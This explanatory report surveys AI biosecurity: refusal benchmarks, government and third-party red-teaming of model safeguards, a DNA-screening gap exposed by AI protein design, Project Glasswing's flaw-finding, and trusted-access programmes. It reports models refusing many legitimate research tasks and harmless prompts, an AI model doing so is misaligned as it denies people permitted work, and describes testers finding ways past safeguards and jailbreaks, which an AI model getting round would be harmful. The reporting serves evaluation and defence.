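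SecureBio now runs the benchmark regularly and publishes the results. Between 29 October and 5 November 2026, the share of the 144 harmless prompts that Claude Opus 5.5 answered rose from 37.3% to 56.7%, while its refusal rate for risky prompts stayed near 99%. A developer would hope for this result after refining its classifiers, although the model still refused more than two in five harmless prompts. Grok 4.7's refusal rate for risky prompts fell from 88.5% to about 80% in roughly a month.

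Regular tracking can show that a safeguard has weakened, but only after the model is public. BioTIER's prompts are also all in English, and it doesn't yet test jailbreaks or grade the quality of the answers a model gives when it doesn't refuse, though SecureBio plans to fill these gaps. A model that scores 99% refuses plain requests but may not withstand a determined attempt to get round its safeguards.

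Models may also do worse when the danger is less obvious. In *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings*, Wintermute, Watson and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 61 legitimate research tasks and 46 fictional ones that looked like real research but concealed a hazard. Across 16 combinations of model and supporting software, agents refused between 7% and 74% of the legitimate tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Many refused legitimate tasks as often as hazardous ones. Such refusals slow both defenders and attackers, and attackers have a strong reason to make their work look legitimate.

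### Tests by governments and other evaluators

The UK AI Security Institute has had much deeper access than most outside testers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the institute tested the biology safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from May 2025 until GPT-5 came out in August. OpenAI gave the institute unreleased prototypes, the reasoning of the AI systems that monitor users, and versions of the models without some safeguards. It also turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The two teams met about once a week. Each time the institute found a weakness, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and the institute tried again.

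The institute filed more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. In response, OpenAI changed the product, changed how it enforced its rules, and retrained classifiers. By the end, the institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger. Its experts could still find general ways past them, but only by using sophisticated techniques and setting off many warnings, which would probably get a real attacker banned.

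This account comes from OpenAI, which had good reason to present the work as a success, though it admits to many faults. The arrangement let the institute check whether each repair worked, which testers who have a model for a week can rarely do more than once. The institute also had information and access that attackers lack, so some of the weaknesses it found would have been much harder for anyone else to find.

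Fixing one company's safeguards hasn't made safeguards in general dependable. When the AI Security Institute published its first tests in 2024, even basic jailbreaks worked on the public models it examined. By December 2025 it had studied more than 30 systems. MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025) reported that the institute found these systems far surpassed PhD-level experts in some aspects of chemistry and biology, and that every one it tested was still vulnerable to jailbreaks. Safeguards were improving, but The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that the institute's staff had still found major gaps in every leading model they tested.

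Its American counterpart was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. By September 2025, CAISI had spent more than a year evaluating the abilities of OpenAI's models in fields including chemistry and biology. But the repairs OpenAI credits to it were to the software security of ChatGPT Agent, where the company fixed two flaws within one business day. The public can see much more of what the British institute's work changed in biology.

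SecureBio had tested other OpenAI models before GPT-6.2 Astra. In April 2026 it had access to GPT-5.5 for a week, with the biology filters off, and found that the model outscored every human expert on its knowledge tests. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that GPT-5.6 Sol, the next flagship, set records on three of the four knowledge tests. Experts who questioned a version of the model without guardrails thought it gave meaningful uplift even to specialists, though they still had to supply judgement that the model lacked.

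The classifiers were off during that assessment, so SecureBio could measure the full safeguards only after OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited group of trusted organisations. The model then refused 66% of BioTIER's high-risk prompts, while the best models refuse over 90%. SecureBio had versions of GPT-6.2 Astra with production safeguards before release, so OpenAI could still change the safeguards before any customer used them.

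| Test | Time with the model | Main published result |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | About three months | More than a dozen reports of weaknesses, followed by repairs |
| SecureBio, GPT-5.5 | One week | Scores above every human expert |
| SecureBio, GPT-5.6 Sol | Ended before release on 26 June | Record scores on three of four knowledge tests; 66% of high-risk prompts refused after release |
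| SecureBio, GPT-6.2 Astra | 18 days | Refusals on one hazardous benchmark raised from 2.1% to 100% |

Other developers use other evaluators. Elon Musk's xAI, for instance, names LatchBio as an outside tester of its Grok models before and after release. Because testers use different tasks and test different versions, readers can't easily tell from the published results which company's model is safest. BioTIER is useful partly because SecureBio gives the same prompts to all the companies' models.

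### Independence and short deadlines

An outside tester needs the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model, and may also need its funding. SecureBio asks companies to pay for some assessments, does others without funding, and discloses which are which. It doesn't accept payment that depends on the results. Developers see its public reports before publication and can ask it to remove confidential business information, but they can't remove unfavourable findings. To stop companies from tuning their models to the test, SecureBio keeps some tasks entirely private and gives developers only summary scores for the others.

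These rules go further than a general promise of independence and follow a published standard, AEF-1. But SecureBio helped write that standard, and no rule can remove a tester's interest in being invited back. SecureBio's published results offer some reassurance. The GPT-6.2 Astra findings embarrassed OpenAI only mildly, because the company had fixed the fault before SecureBio published them. The 66% figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is stronger evidence of independence, because SecureBio published it with no fix to report.

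Government testers don't depend on a developer for their income, but they can come under political pressure. In November 2026, PBS News published an Associated Press story, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), which said that officials at the American centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department.

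Time is a more immediate limit than money. In a week or two, a small team can do little more than run automated benchmarks and have a few experts question the model. A problem found late may also leave too little time for a repair before release. SecureBio delivered its final report on GPT-6.2 Astra four days before the release, and the repair after its first findings had taken up to a week. If the fault had appeared only in the last versions, OpenAI might have had to choose between delaying the launch and relying on its classifiers.

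### Whether any law requires testing

US federal policy on testing models before release is voluntary and has mostly concerned hacking. President Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May 2026 that would have created a voluntary process for companies to share new models with the government before release. He postponed it over fears that it could shrink America's lead over China, according to Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026). Eight days later, OpenAI offered selected government agencies access to its life-sciences model. Buntz commented in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access* (2026) that the company was now setting its own terms for such access in biology.

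Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reported that the final version gives the government up to 30 days to review a model, down from 90 in an earlier draft. The order also states that it doesn't authorise a mandatory licensing system.

The order doesn't fill the gap in biology either. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that officials use secret benchmarks of a model's cyber abilities to decide whether to ask for early access. A model that was outstanding at virology but ordinary at hacking could fall outside the scheme. The Federation also objects that the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. The White House finalised the testing framework in August but hadn't published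 it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

OpenAI asked Congress that month for mandatory rules, including independent assessment and evaluation before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). The White House instead reached a voluntary accord on 29 September with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the year. They face no penalty for missing that deadline, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). An auditor with continuing access could do more than a tester who has 18 days, but only with enough knowledge of biology to recognise a problem.

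British testing is voluntary too. In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended that approach but declined to rule out a law, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, but its text doesn't require the evaluators to be outsiders.

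Three bills before Congress or in draft would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to organise evaluations, and would let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The MONITOR Act would require approval before any release of an advanced model. Both it and the FRONTIER Act would leave testing to independent organisations, which could make work like SecureBio's, now voluntary, a legal requirement. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models even before internal use.

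Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. SecureBio tested four successive OpenAI flagship models, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, in less than eight months.

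## Cases in which defenders found a weakness first and repaired it

OpenAI could repair GPT-6.2 Astra within days because it owned the model. Many of the weaknesses that AI exposes are in things no AI company owns, such as a DNA supplier's screening program or a web browser. In two well-documented cases, one in DNA synthesis screening and the other in software security, defenders searched for such weaknesses without waiting for an attack and repaired at least some of what they found.

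### A gap in DNA screening

In late 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. He and Bruce Wittmann, a protein engineer at the company, found that the software DNA suppliers use to screen orders often failed to recognise dangerous proteins after an AI design tool had altered them.

*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, Science, 2025) describes a study done entirely on computers. The researchers generated about 76,000 altered versions of 72 harmful proteins, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. Four developers of screening software then tested their products on these designs. The products flagged nearly all the original proteins but were unreliable on the altered versions, although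 some did better than others. After updates, they caught an average of 97% of the versions that computer predictions rated most likely to work.

Anyone who learned of the gap before it was repaired might have misused it, so the team had to decide whom to tell. Horvitz consulted Microsoft's security staff and adopted their approach to a "zero-day", a software flaw that has no patch yet, which they keep confidential until a patch is ready. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* says that Horvitz and Wittmann first contacted the leaders of two large DNA suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, and then brought in people who write screening software. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) reports that they also alerted the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, and biosecurity experts in US federal agencies.

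The confidential work took ten months, and the whole project took about two years. In Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, Horvitz writes that the team waited to publish until suppliers had widely adopted the updates.

Software companies normally publish the details of a flaw once users have had time to install the patch, but Wittmann and colleagues restricted the details of the flaw they found even after it was repaired. They sorted their data and code into tiers by hazard and put the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva, in charge of access. Researchers who want the material must state their identity, employer and purpose, satisfy a committee of biosecurity experts, and sign an agreement that includes non-disclosure terms. IBBIS can declassify material if the risk subsides, and Microsoft has given it an endowment to run the scheme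 permanently.

To Horvitz's knowledge, no leading journal had accepted such an arrangement before. It makes the study harder for outsiders to check, and some experts the team consulted had argued for full openness so that others could reproduce and extend the work.

### What a 97% detection rate is worth

The updates restored most of the detection that screening had lost to AI, but the last few percent can matter. Suppose, using invented numbers, that screening used to miss 1% of orders for a harmful protein and now misses 3% of orders for altered versions. Three times as many orders get past this check. If only a third of the altered proteins work, the attacker has gained nothing. If they all work, the uplift factor for this step is 3, and to cancel that gain other defences would have to stop two thirds of the attempts that would otherwise succeed.

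Nobody knows the real share, because the team never made any of the proteins. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, called laboratory tests an important reality check in Michigan Public's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025), but noted that treaties against biological weapons might rule them out. Clara Schoeder of the University of Leipzig made a similar criticism in heise online's *Study: Potentially dangerous AI-generated proteins are not always recognised*, and added that making such proteins still takes a lot of expertise. The gap did exist and is now much smaller, but its danger has only been predicted, not tested.

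The case also gives only limited support to early access, because anyone could already download the AI tools in the study and defenders had no head start. This makes W zero in the timing condition T_D ≤ W + T_A, so the ten months of repair work were fast enough only if no attacker took less time.

Having few opponents helped defenders. James Diggans, head of policy and biosecurity at Twist, told reporters that the company had referred orders to law enforcement fewer than five times in ten years. Diggans said the number of people really trying to misuse synthetic DNA "may be very close to zero". This suggests that N, the number of attempts, is low, but it also means that screening has rarely been tested against real attackers. Suppliers can also count only the attempts they recognise.

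The project is stronger evidence for the later steps. The team foresaw a specific misuse, built a defence and got it into use. It helped that DNA orders pass through a supplier's software, which the team could update. A few years earlier, researchers had shown that an AI tool for drug discovery could propose 40,000 potentially toxic molecules in less than six hours. They withheld the structures and published a warning, but had no repair to offer.

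### Who has to screen

An update has no effect on orders that never go through the updated software. When the Science study appeared, screening was voluntary in the United States, and some companies were selling benchtop machines that let laboratories make their own DNA.

On 5 November 2026, the US government published a policy requiring federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from approved suppliers, who must verify their customers and screen their orders. The rules take effect in stages over 340 days, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by Science. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening as real progress.

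The policy binds only federally funded researchers in the United States. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology hopes it will prompt suppliers to screen all their customers anyway. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins worries about benchtop machines already in laboratories, since the policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins but doesn't require them to. The National Institute of Standards and Technology has to oversee all this on a short timetable, and Endy doubts it will get the money to do so.

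NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* urges extending the screening requirement beyond federal grantees, which Congress could do. In January, senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would direct the Commerce Department to make gene synthesis companies screen orders and customers, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The Senate referred the bill to a committee. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks American rules may also spread screening abroad, because foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell to American customers. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand have their own efforts under way.

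Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, give the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio's measures of success for 2030. More than 80% of suppliers would screen both orders and customers, and 90% would recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second target applies to the suppliers that screen, about 72% of all suppliers would meet both. An attacker who chose a supplier at random would be caught at most 72% of the time. That would offset an uplift factor of about 3.6 on this route.

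That estimate is generous. Some of this screening existed before AI, so it belongs in the baseline. Attackers also wouldn't choose at random if they knew which suppliers were weakest, so Sentinel Bio wants policies and public disclosures to keep them uncertain.

### Whether detection can keep up with design

Endy is less confident about the technology than about the policy. In a report for the Hoover Institution, Endy and colleagues asked whether it is easier to get a language model to design a new harmful biological function or to use AI to detect one that nobody has seen before. Endy still wasn't sure of the answer when The Washington Times (2025) asked about the Microsoft repair.

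The repair dealt with altered versions of known proteins, so the developers at least had the originals to compare them with. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* predicts that screening may keep the most dangerous agents out of general reach for many years, but that advances in designing proteins from scratch will gradually undermine it. Largely the same team has since returned to the problem in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026).

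One possible answer is to screen proteins by function rather than resemblance. *Beyond sequence similarity* (2026) argues that this is feasible because working proteins must obey physical and chemical constraints that an AI model can learn. It recommends starting with toxins, which are the most tractable. A more basic obstacle, according to *ADAPT* (2026), is that the field has no workable definition of a concerning sequence, so regulators cannot enforce a minimum standard. Another approach, Google DeepMind's SynthID Bio, watermarks AI-designed proteins without impairing their function. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* calls it a proof of concept. It would help suppliers only with designs from tools that apply the watermark, and developers of freely available tools may not apply it.

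Suppliers can't solve the problem just by making their software flag more sequences. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* (2026) cites a test of BLAST, a standard program for comparing sequences, in which an average of 34% of results wrongly indicated a resemblance to a pathogen or toxin. Somebody has to investigate such alarms. Schoeder warns that slow authorisation could hold up legitimate work, including vaccines based on viral sequences, so trying to catch the last 3% could delay other defenders.

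In Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*, Horvitz expects new weaknesses to keep appearing and imagines screening software that gets regular updates in the background, much as Windows does. Early access would help with this, because the developer of a new protein-design model could let screening companies test their software against it before release. Horvitz and Wittmann had to start after the design tools were public. Some screening companies already use GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's life-science model.

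### What Project Glasswing found

Project Glasswing gave defenders a head start. In early April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. They included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation (Help Net Security, *Anthropic: Claude Mythos identified 10,000+ software flaws*). On 2 June, Anthropic announced places for about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, became publicly available later that month.

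The clearest success was in Firefox, Mozilla's browser. Mozilla had already used Claude Opus 4.6 to find and fix 22 security flaws in version 148. An early version of Mythos Preview then helped it find 271 more, which it fixed in version 150, according to Mozilla's account in Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026). Version 150 came out in the third week of April, about seven weeks before the public could use a model of this class. TechRepublic's *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026) reported that Mozilla's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, wrote that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively".

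All four links in the chain held here, at least for people who installed the new version. The twelvefold increase may overstate how much better the new model was, since Mozilla may have searched harder the second time and had more practice.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company's partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their software by 22 May. Several said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious.

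These are counts of flaws found, and nobody knows how many of them attackers would have discovered. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, published on Schneier on Security, the security technologist Bruce Schneier rejected the common belief that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws and criticised Anthropic for withholding the details. If he is right about the model, early access added little, because both defenders and attackers could have done the same work with models already on sale. Mozilla's results count against this view, though one browser is narrow evidence. Anthropic says that public models can find many flaws, but not the most sophisticated ones.

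### Why so few of the flaws were fixed

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Its figures for serious flaws show how much work follows a discovery:

| Open-source flaws of high or critical severity, 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Identified by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
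| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Some maintainers asked to see flaws before anyone had checked them, so the 530 include unchecked reports that are not counted in the middle rows. Of the checked flaws, about 9% were false alarms, and more than a third did not warrant the severity rating the model had given them. Serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch. Several maintainers said they were badly short of capacity, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

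The May figures were early. Maintainers usually have 90 days to patch a flaw before it becomes public, and Anthropic expected many more patches to follow. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, 1,596 flaws of all severities had been reported to open-source maintainers by 22 May, and 97 of them, or about 6%, were confirmed as patched. The true number was probably higher, because maintainers sometimes patch a flaw without announcing it, but even several times as many patches would have left most of the reported flaws open.

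AI has helped more with finding flaws than with fixing them. Developers have to test that a patch doesn't break anything else, and the administrators who install it have to test it again. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) cites the faulty CrowdStrike update that disrupted airports in 2024. In Landolt and colleagues' game, too, early access produced patches sooner but didn't speed up their installation.

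Companies that own their code have done much better. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws using Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model. They had the authority to change the code and staff who could do it, which seems to have mattered more for fixing flaws than having the most capable model.

DNA screening is closer to Firefox than to the open-source projects, because a few developers write the screening software and an industry group connects many of the suppliers. Horvitz's team could therefore achieve a lot by persuading a small number of people. Cleaning indoor air would require persuading far more people, because every building has its own owner and budget.

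Ee and Kraprayoon worry most about organisations such as hospitals and water utilities, which run critical systems but have few security staff. They compare restricted access to a quarantine, like the controls that kept COVID-19 largely out of China for two years. China's vaccines were weaker than Western mRNA vaccines, and many vulnerable elderly people hadn't taken them. When the controls ended, a wave of deaths followed. Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to decide which defenders need help first, pay for tools those defenders can use, and send engineers to install them. The US health research agency ARPA-H is already spending more than $40 million on software to find and patch security flaws in hospital systems.

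### SecureBio's case for preparing before a "Bio Mythos"

In August 2026, SecureBio asked what would happen if a model made a similar leap in biology, which it called a "Bio Mythos" moment. It credited Glasswing with giving defenders valuable time but considered it an improvised success that depended on one company choosing to act responsibly. The public release of Fable 5 went less smoothly.

According to SecureBio, government officials feared that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use its hacking abilities. They raised this with Anthropic informally because no established process existed. The Commerce Department then reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from the model. In response, Anthropic withdrew it worldwide. The department has since lifted its restrictions and public access has resumed, but the department keeps the right to reimpose them.

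An intervention like this also affects defenders. A vaccine laboratory or screening company that had built its work around Fable 5 would have lost the model along with everyone else. A ban on foreign users would especially affect biodefence teams outside the United States. A programme to support defenders in an emergency would need an advance agreement on who keeps access when officials shut a model down.

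SecureBio expects officials to find a biology model harder to judge than one that can attack software. An AI model can find a software flaw, write an exploit and use it entirely on computers, and security experts have spent years describing the milestones to watch for. In biology, someone still has to get materials and equipment and carry out the work. A model might help a lot with one part of that and hardly at all with another, so officials would have to weigh degrees of uplift, with no obvious point at which to act.

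SecureBio tracks the trend with its Bio Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on several benchmarks into a single score. The index has risen clearly over successive generations of models. Some newer models score below older ones from the same family, but only because they refuse more questions. Officials can use the steady rise for planning, but they can't tell from it which score is dangerous. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial is a reason not to read too much into such scores.

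SecureBio makes three proposals:

- **Access for independent evaluators.** The federal government would require independent biology tests of any model it buys or deploys. Developers that submit their models and fix the problems would get some protection from lawsuits.
- **Standard tests.** Evaluators would run the same tests in the same way on every model, so that scores from different companies and dates mean the same thing.
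- **Restricted access by default.** National rules, instead of each company's own, would keep advanced biological abilities from users whose identity nobody has verified.

The first two measures would have given officials worried about Fable 5 test results to support their arguments. But these measures would mainly affect developers that want government customers or legal protection, and a foreign company that publishes its model's weights may want neither. The third can't restrict a model that people have already downloaded. SecureBio evaluates models for a living, so it would also gain from a rule requiring evaluation, although that doesn't make the proposal wrong.

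SecureBio acknowledges that its plan doesn't settle who should declare that a model has become dangerous, or what should happen next. Project Glasswing was mainly about that next step, with partners using the model to repair their own products. None of the three proposals would produce a better diagnostic test or a stock of masks. To get those, someone would have to choose in advance an organization to play the role in biology that Mozilla played in software, and make sure it had the money and staff to use the model.

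### How far the comparison with software goes

DNA screening is software, so its repair resembled the patches Mozilla can send to users over the internet. A person's immune system or a building's ventilation can't be repaired that way. The screening case is therefore weak evidence of how quickly early access would lead to physical defences.

Software defenders can also check their work more easily, because they can rerun the attack on the repaired program. Biosecurity teams can test whether screening flags a design, but they can't safely make a harmful protein to find out whether a missed design was dangerous. They may therefore spend months closing a harmless gap while a serious one stays open. Casadevall praised the Microsoft study but asked what other weaknesses remain unknown.

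A patch removes a software flaw from each machine that installs it, whereas a screening update only raises the odds that a supplier will catch a dangerous order. Software developers can also publish what they learned once most users have installed the patch, but the data from the DNA study may have to stay restricted for years, since some suppliers might never update and others don't screen at all. That would leave fewer people able to learn from the repair and improve on it.

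However, the need for physical work helps biological defenders. A hacker with a working exploit can use it at once against thousands of targets, but someone who obtained DNA for a harmful protein would still need the skill and equipment to turn it into a weapon. Diggans also says that cybersecurity has many attackers, while biotechnology has a handful, if any.

Glasswing's partners had a head start of about 60 days. If an attacker then needed only a few days to find and exploit a flaw, a patch that took two weeks would be in time, but one that waited in a queue for six months would not. The DNA team had no head start and took ten months, but as far as anyone knows it still finished in time.

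Defenders can't rely on that margin indefinitely, because it would shrink if AI became much better at guiding laboratory work or if more people tried. Gronvall considers DNA screening necessary but only one tool among many, and wants more money for vaccine research and hospital preparedness, which would help whether the next pandemic is natural or deliberate.

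## Trusted access for biodefence: what the programmes have done so far

Project Glasswing's partners had a head start of about two months, which was long enough to repair a web browser. Most biological defences take longer to build, so biosecurity programmes have mainly offered vetted users continuing access to models that the public can't use. OpenAI launched Rosalind Biodefense in May 2026. Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in its Life Sciences Verification Program by early September, and the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab in October. These announcements are mostly about access, money and planned work, which can help defenders but are not yet defences.

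### Who gets access, and on what terms

In April 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-sciences research. Through its Rosalind Biodefense programme, OpenAI pays for selected developers to use the model and helps them launch what they build. OpenAI wants tools that model epidemics, detect outbreaks early, screen for threats or slow the spread of disease without drugs. Universities, nonprofits, mission-driven companies and government-affiliated teams from any country can apply.

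At the same time, OpenAI opened a separate access route for selected US agencies and allied governments with approved public health or biodefence missions. Under conditions added in its June action plan, OpenAI expects these users to do defined work, use authorised staff, protect data strongly, and have experts review any science the model contributes to.

The most detailed public rules are in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, which covers the company's mainline models. Organisations that want GPT-Rosalind apply separately. Applicants must prove who they are, where they work and that they have authority to apply, and must describe a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. Many uses are possible, including vaccine development, diagnostics, data analysis and supervised teaching, but each customer may do only what its approved application describes.

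Customers do much of the monitoring themselves. They must confirm that staff have a way to report misconduct, that they have controls against insider threats, such as regular reviews of who has access, and that a named person watches for those threats. If they suspect misuse or unauthorised access, they must tell OpenAI within 24 hours, and OpenAI can suspend them without a refund. They also agree to cover other people's losses if someone uses their access in breach of the rules, unless they are a government body that cannot legally agree to this.

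The 24 hours begin only when somebody at the institution becomes suspicious, and a careful insider could use the model for months before that. Until then, OpenAI's own monitoring would have to detect the misuse, which is difficult if the insider's questions resemble the approved work.

Anthropic's programme gives participants Claude Mythos 5.1 with biology safeguards designed for professional research, and leaves the model's other safeguards in place. Anthropic developed the programme with the US government and didn't name the first participants. Only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 at that point, but Anthropic said it was working with the government to admit more partners in the US and abroad. Anthropic has since offered a newer model to vetted organisations, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

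Vetted users can lose access to a model for reasons unrelated to their conduct. Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations after the government lifted export controls on it. A team that lost access halfway through designing a diagnostic test would need a second model to continue.

### How the company rules compare with NTI's tiers

In January 2026, before either programme began, the nonprofit NTI, which works on nuclear and biological threats, proposed a general framework for deciding who should get access to what. The framework is for specialised tools trained on biological data to make predictions or designs, not general chat models.

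The checks depend on how dangerous the tool is and how much of it the user receives. Someone who downloads a full model can remove its safeguards and pass it on. Someone who uses a copy that the developer still runs can do neither, and the developer can watch for unusual requests. NTI therefore sets lighter checks for hosted copies:

| Risk level of the tool | Who may have the full model | Who may use a hosted copy |
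|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Identified, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | The same, with a reason to use the tool | Identified, legitimate users |
| 4, high | The same, with a specific project that requires it | The same, with a reason to use the tool |

To count as identified and legitimate, a user needs a working email address or phone number and a relevant affiliation. Showing a reason takes more evidence, such as a video call or identity document, plus publications or other signs that the user belongs to the scientific community. For a specific project, the developer would check grant documents or speak to a colleague of the user who knows the plans. For their riskiest orders, DNA suppliers often also ask for the signature of an institution's biosafety officer.

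OpenAI and Anthropic host their models, so even at the highest risk level NTI would require only a reason for access. OpenAI's rules for mainline models are stricter. They limit customers to the uses they applied for and add insider controls that NTI's checks don't include. The extra caution is reasonable, because a general model can help with many parts of a project, while a specialised tool usually helps with only one. But many specialised tools have no checks. Most of the potentially dangerous ones in the survey that Chan and colleagues cite were fully open source, which NTI would allow only at level 1.

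NTI gives fair access the same weight as security. It warns that tests of legitimacy tend to favour established, well-funded institutions over newer and poorer ones, especially in the Global South. One person it interviewed wanted a human to judge applications, since an automated check may not recognise a small institute with no website. Hosted tools can help such institutes, because using them doesn't require powerful computers or much technical skill.

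The companies' conditions could cancel that benefit. A small public health laboratory may have nobody to put in charge of insider threats, and its lawyers may refuse to accept open-ended liability. Anthropic initially limited access to US organisations, which excluded foreign laboratories regardless of their security. The 2026 Ebola outbreak began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and the laboratories best placed to notice the next outbreak may be among those that would struggle most to qualify.

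### What the partners plan to build

OpenAI named several organisations when it launched Rosalind Biodefense and expanded government access. Their stated plans are at different distances from a working defence:

| Organisation | Stated work | What would still have to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth Eon Biosecurity | Screening DNA orders by what a sequence does | Tests for missed threats and false alarms, then adoption by suppliers |
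| Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | Finding better candidates for medical countermeasures | Laboratory tests, trials, approval and manufacture |
| Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory | Faster screening of altered enzymes for treatments and countermeasures | The same |
| CEPI | Faster vaccine development, including for the Ebola outbreak | Trials, approval, manufacture and delivery |

In May these were plans. Fourth Eon's co-founder, Gary Abel, was "excited to test" the model, and the Applied Physics Laboratory planned to build it into an existing protein-engineering platform. Shankar Sundaram, who directs Livermore's Bioresilience Incubator, said the laboratory was examining how AI could help its scientists. OpenAI didn't report a finished defence from any of them, which is unsurprising on launch day.

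Fourth Eon probably has the shortest route to a defence, because its product is software. The company could measure the benefit fairly easily by running the same test orders through its system with and without GPT-Rosalind, then comparing how many dangerous orders it missed and how many harmless ones it flagged.

Unlike a software company, Livermore has supercomputers and laboratories in the same institution, so its scientists can test the model's suggestions and use the results in the next round of design. That should reduce the risk of collecting impressive computer designs that nobody checks, though it does not shorten clinical trials.

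Most of CEPI's wait for the Bundibugyo vaccine in 2026 came after a manufacturer had made the first doses, so design was only a small part of the delay. A model that made design instant would not have shortened the wait after those doses were made. CEPI might gain more by using GPT-Rosalind between outbreaks, for instance to choose which prototype vaccines to prepare.

Anthropic has published its own laboratory result. Many drugs work by attaching to a particular molecule in the body, and an early step in making them is to design a "binder", something that attaches firmly to that molecule. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design binders with freely available tools, and two outside organisations tested the designs. Nearly half of them worked, across 12 targets, compared with a typical rate of 10% to 15%. At that rate, a team would need to test about ten designs to get five working binders, instead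 of 33 to 50.

On three of the targets, one of them a viral protein, the model's designs bound ten times as tightly as the best entries in a public competition. The comparison for the viral protein left out an entry that attached to a different part of the protein and did about as well. The results are still better evidence than a partner's statement of intent, because outsiders tested physical molecules. But Anthropic ran the project, so the results did not come from the access programme, and a molecule that binds well is still far from being an approved drug. Molecular design is also one of the abilities that Anthropic withholds from users of the public model, because attackers could use it too.

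Separately, Mythos 5.1 made seven freely available biology models run up to 2.5 times as fast, and Anthropic plans to publish the improvements. They cut estimated computing costs by 30% to 60% on some analyses, which would help laboratories with little money. Everyone else who runs the models would get the same saving, so the improvements would not give defenders a head start.

In its action plan, OpenAI promises to try its tools in preparedness exercises and small operational trials, with clear measures of whether readiness improves. It also intends to publish general findings when this would not reveal anything dangerous. The findings would be most useful if they included partners that tried the model and gave up on it, because outsiders couldn't tell from successes alone how often access leads to a defence.

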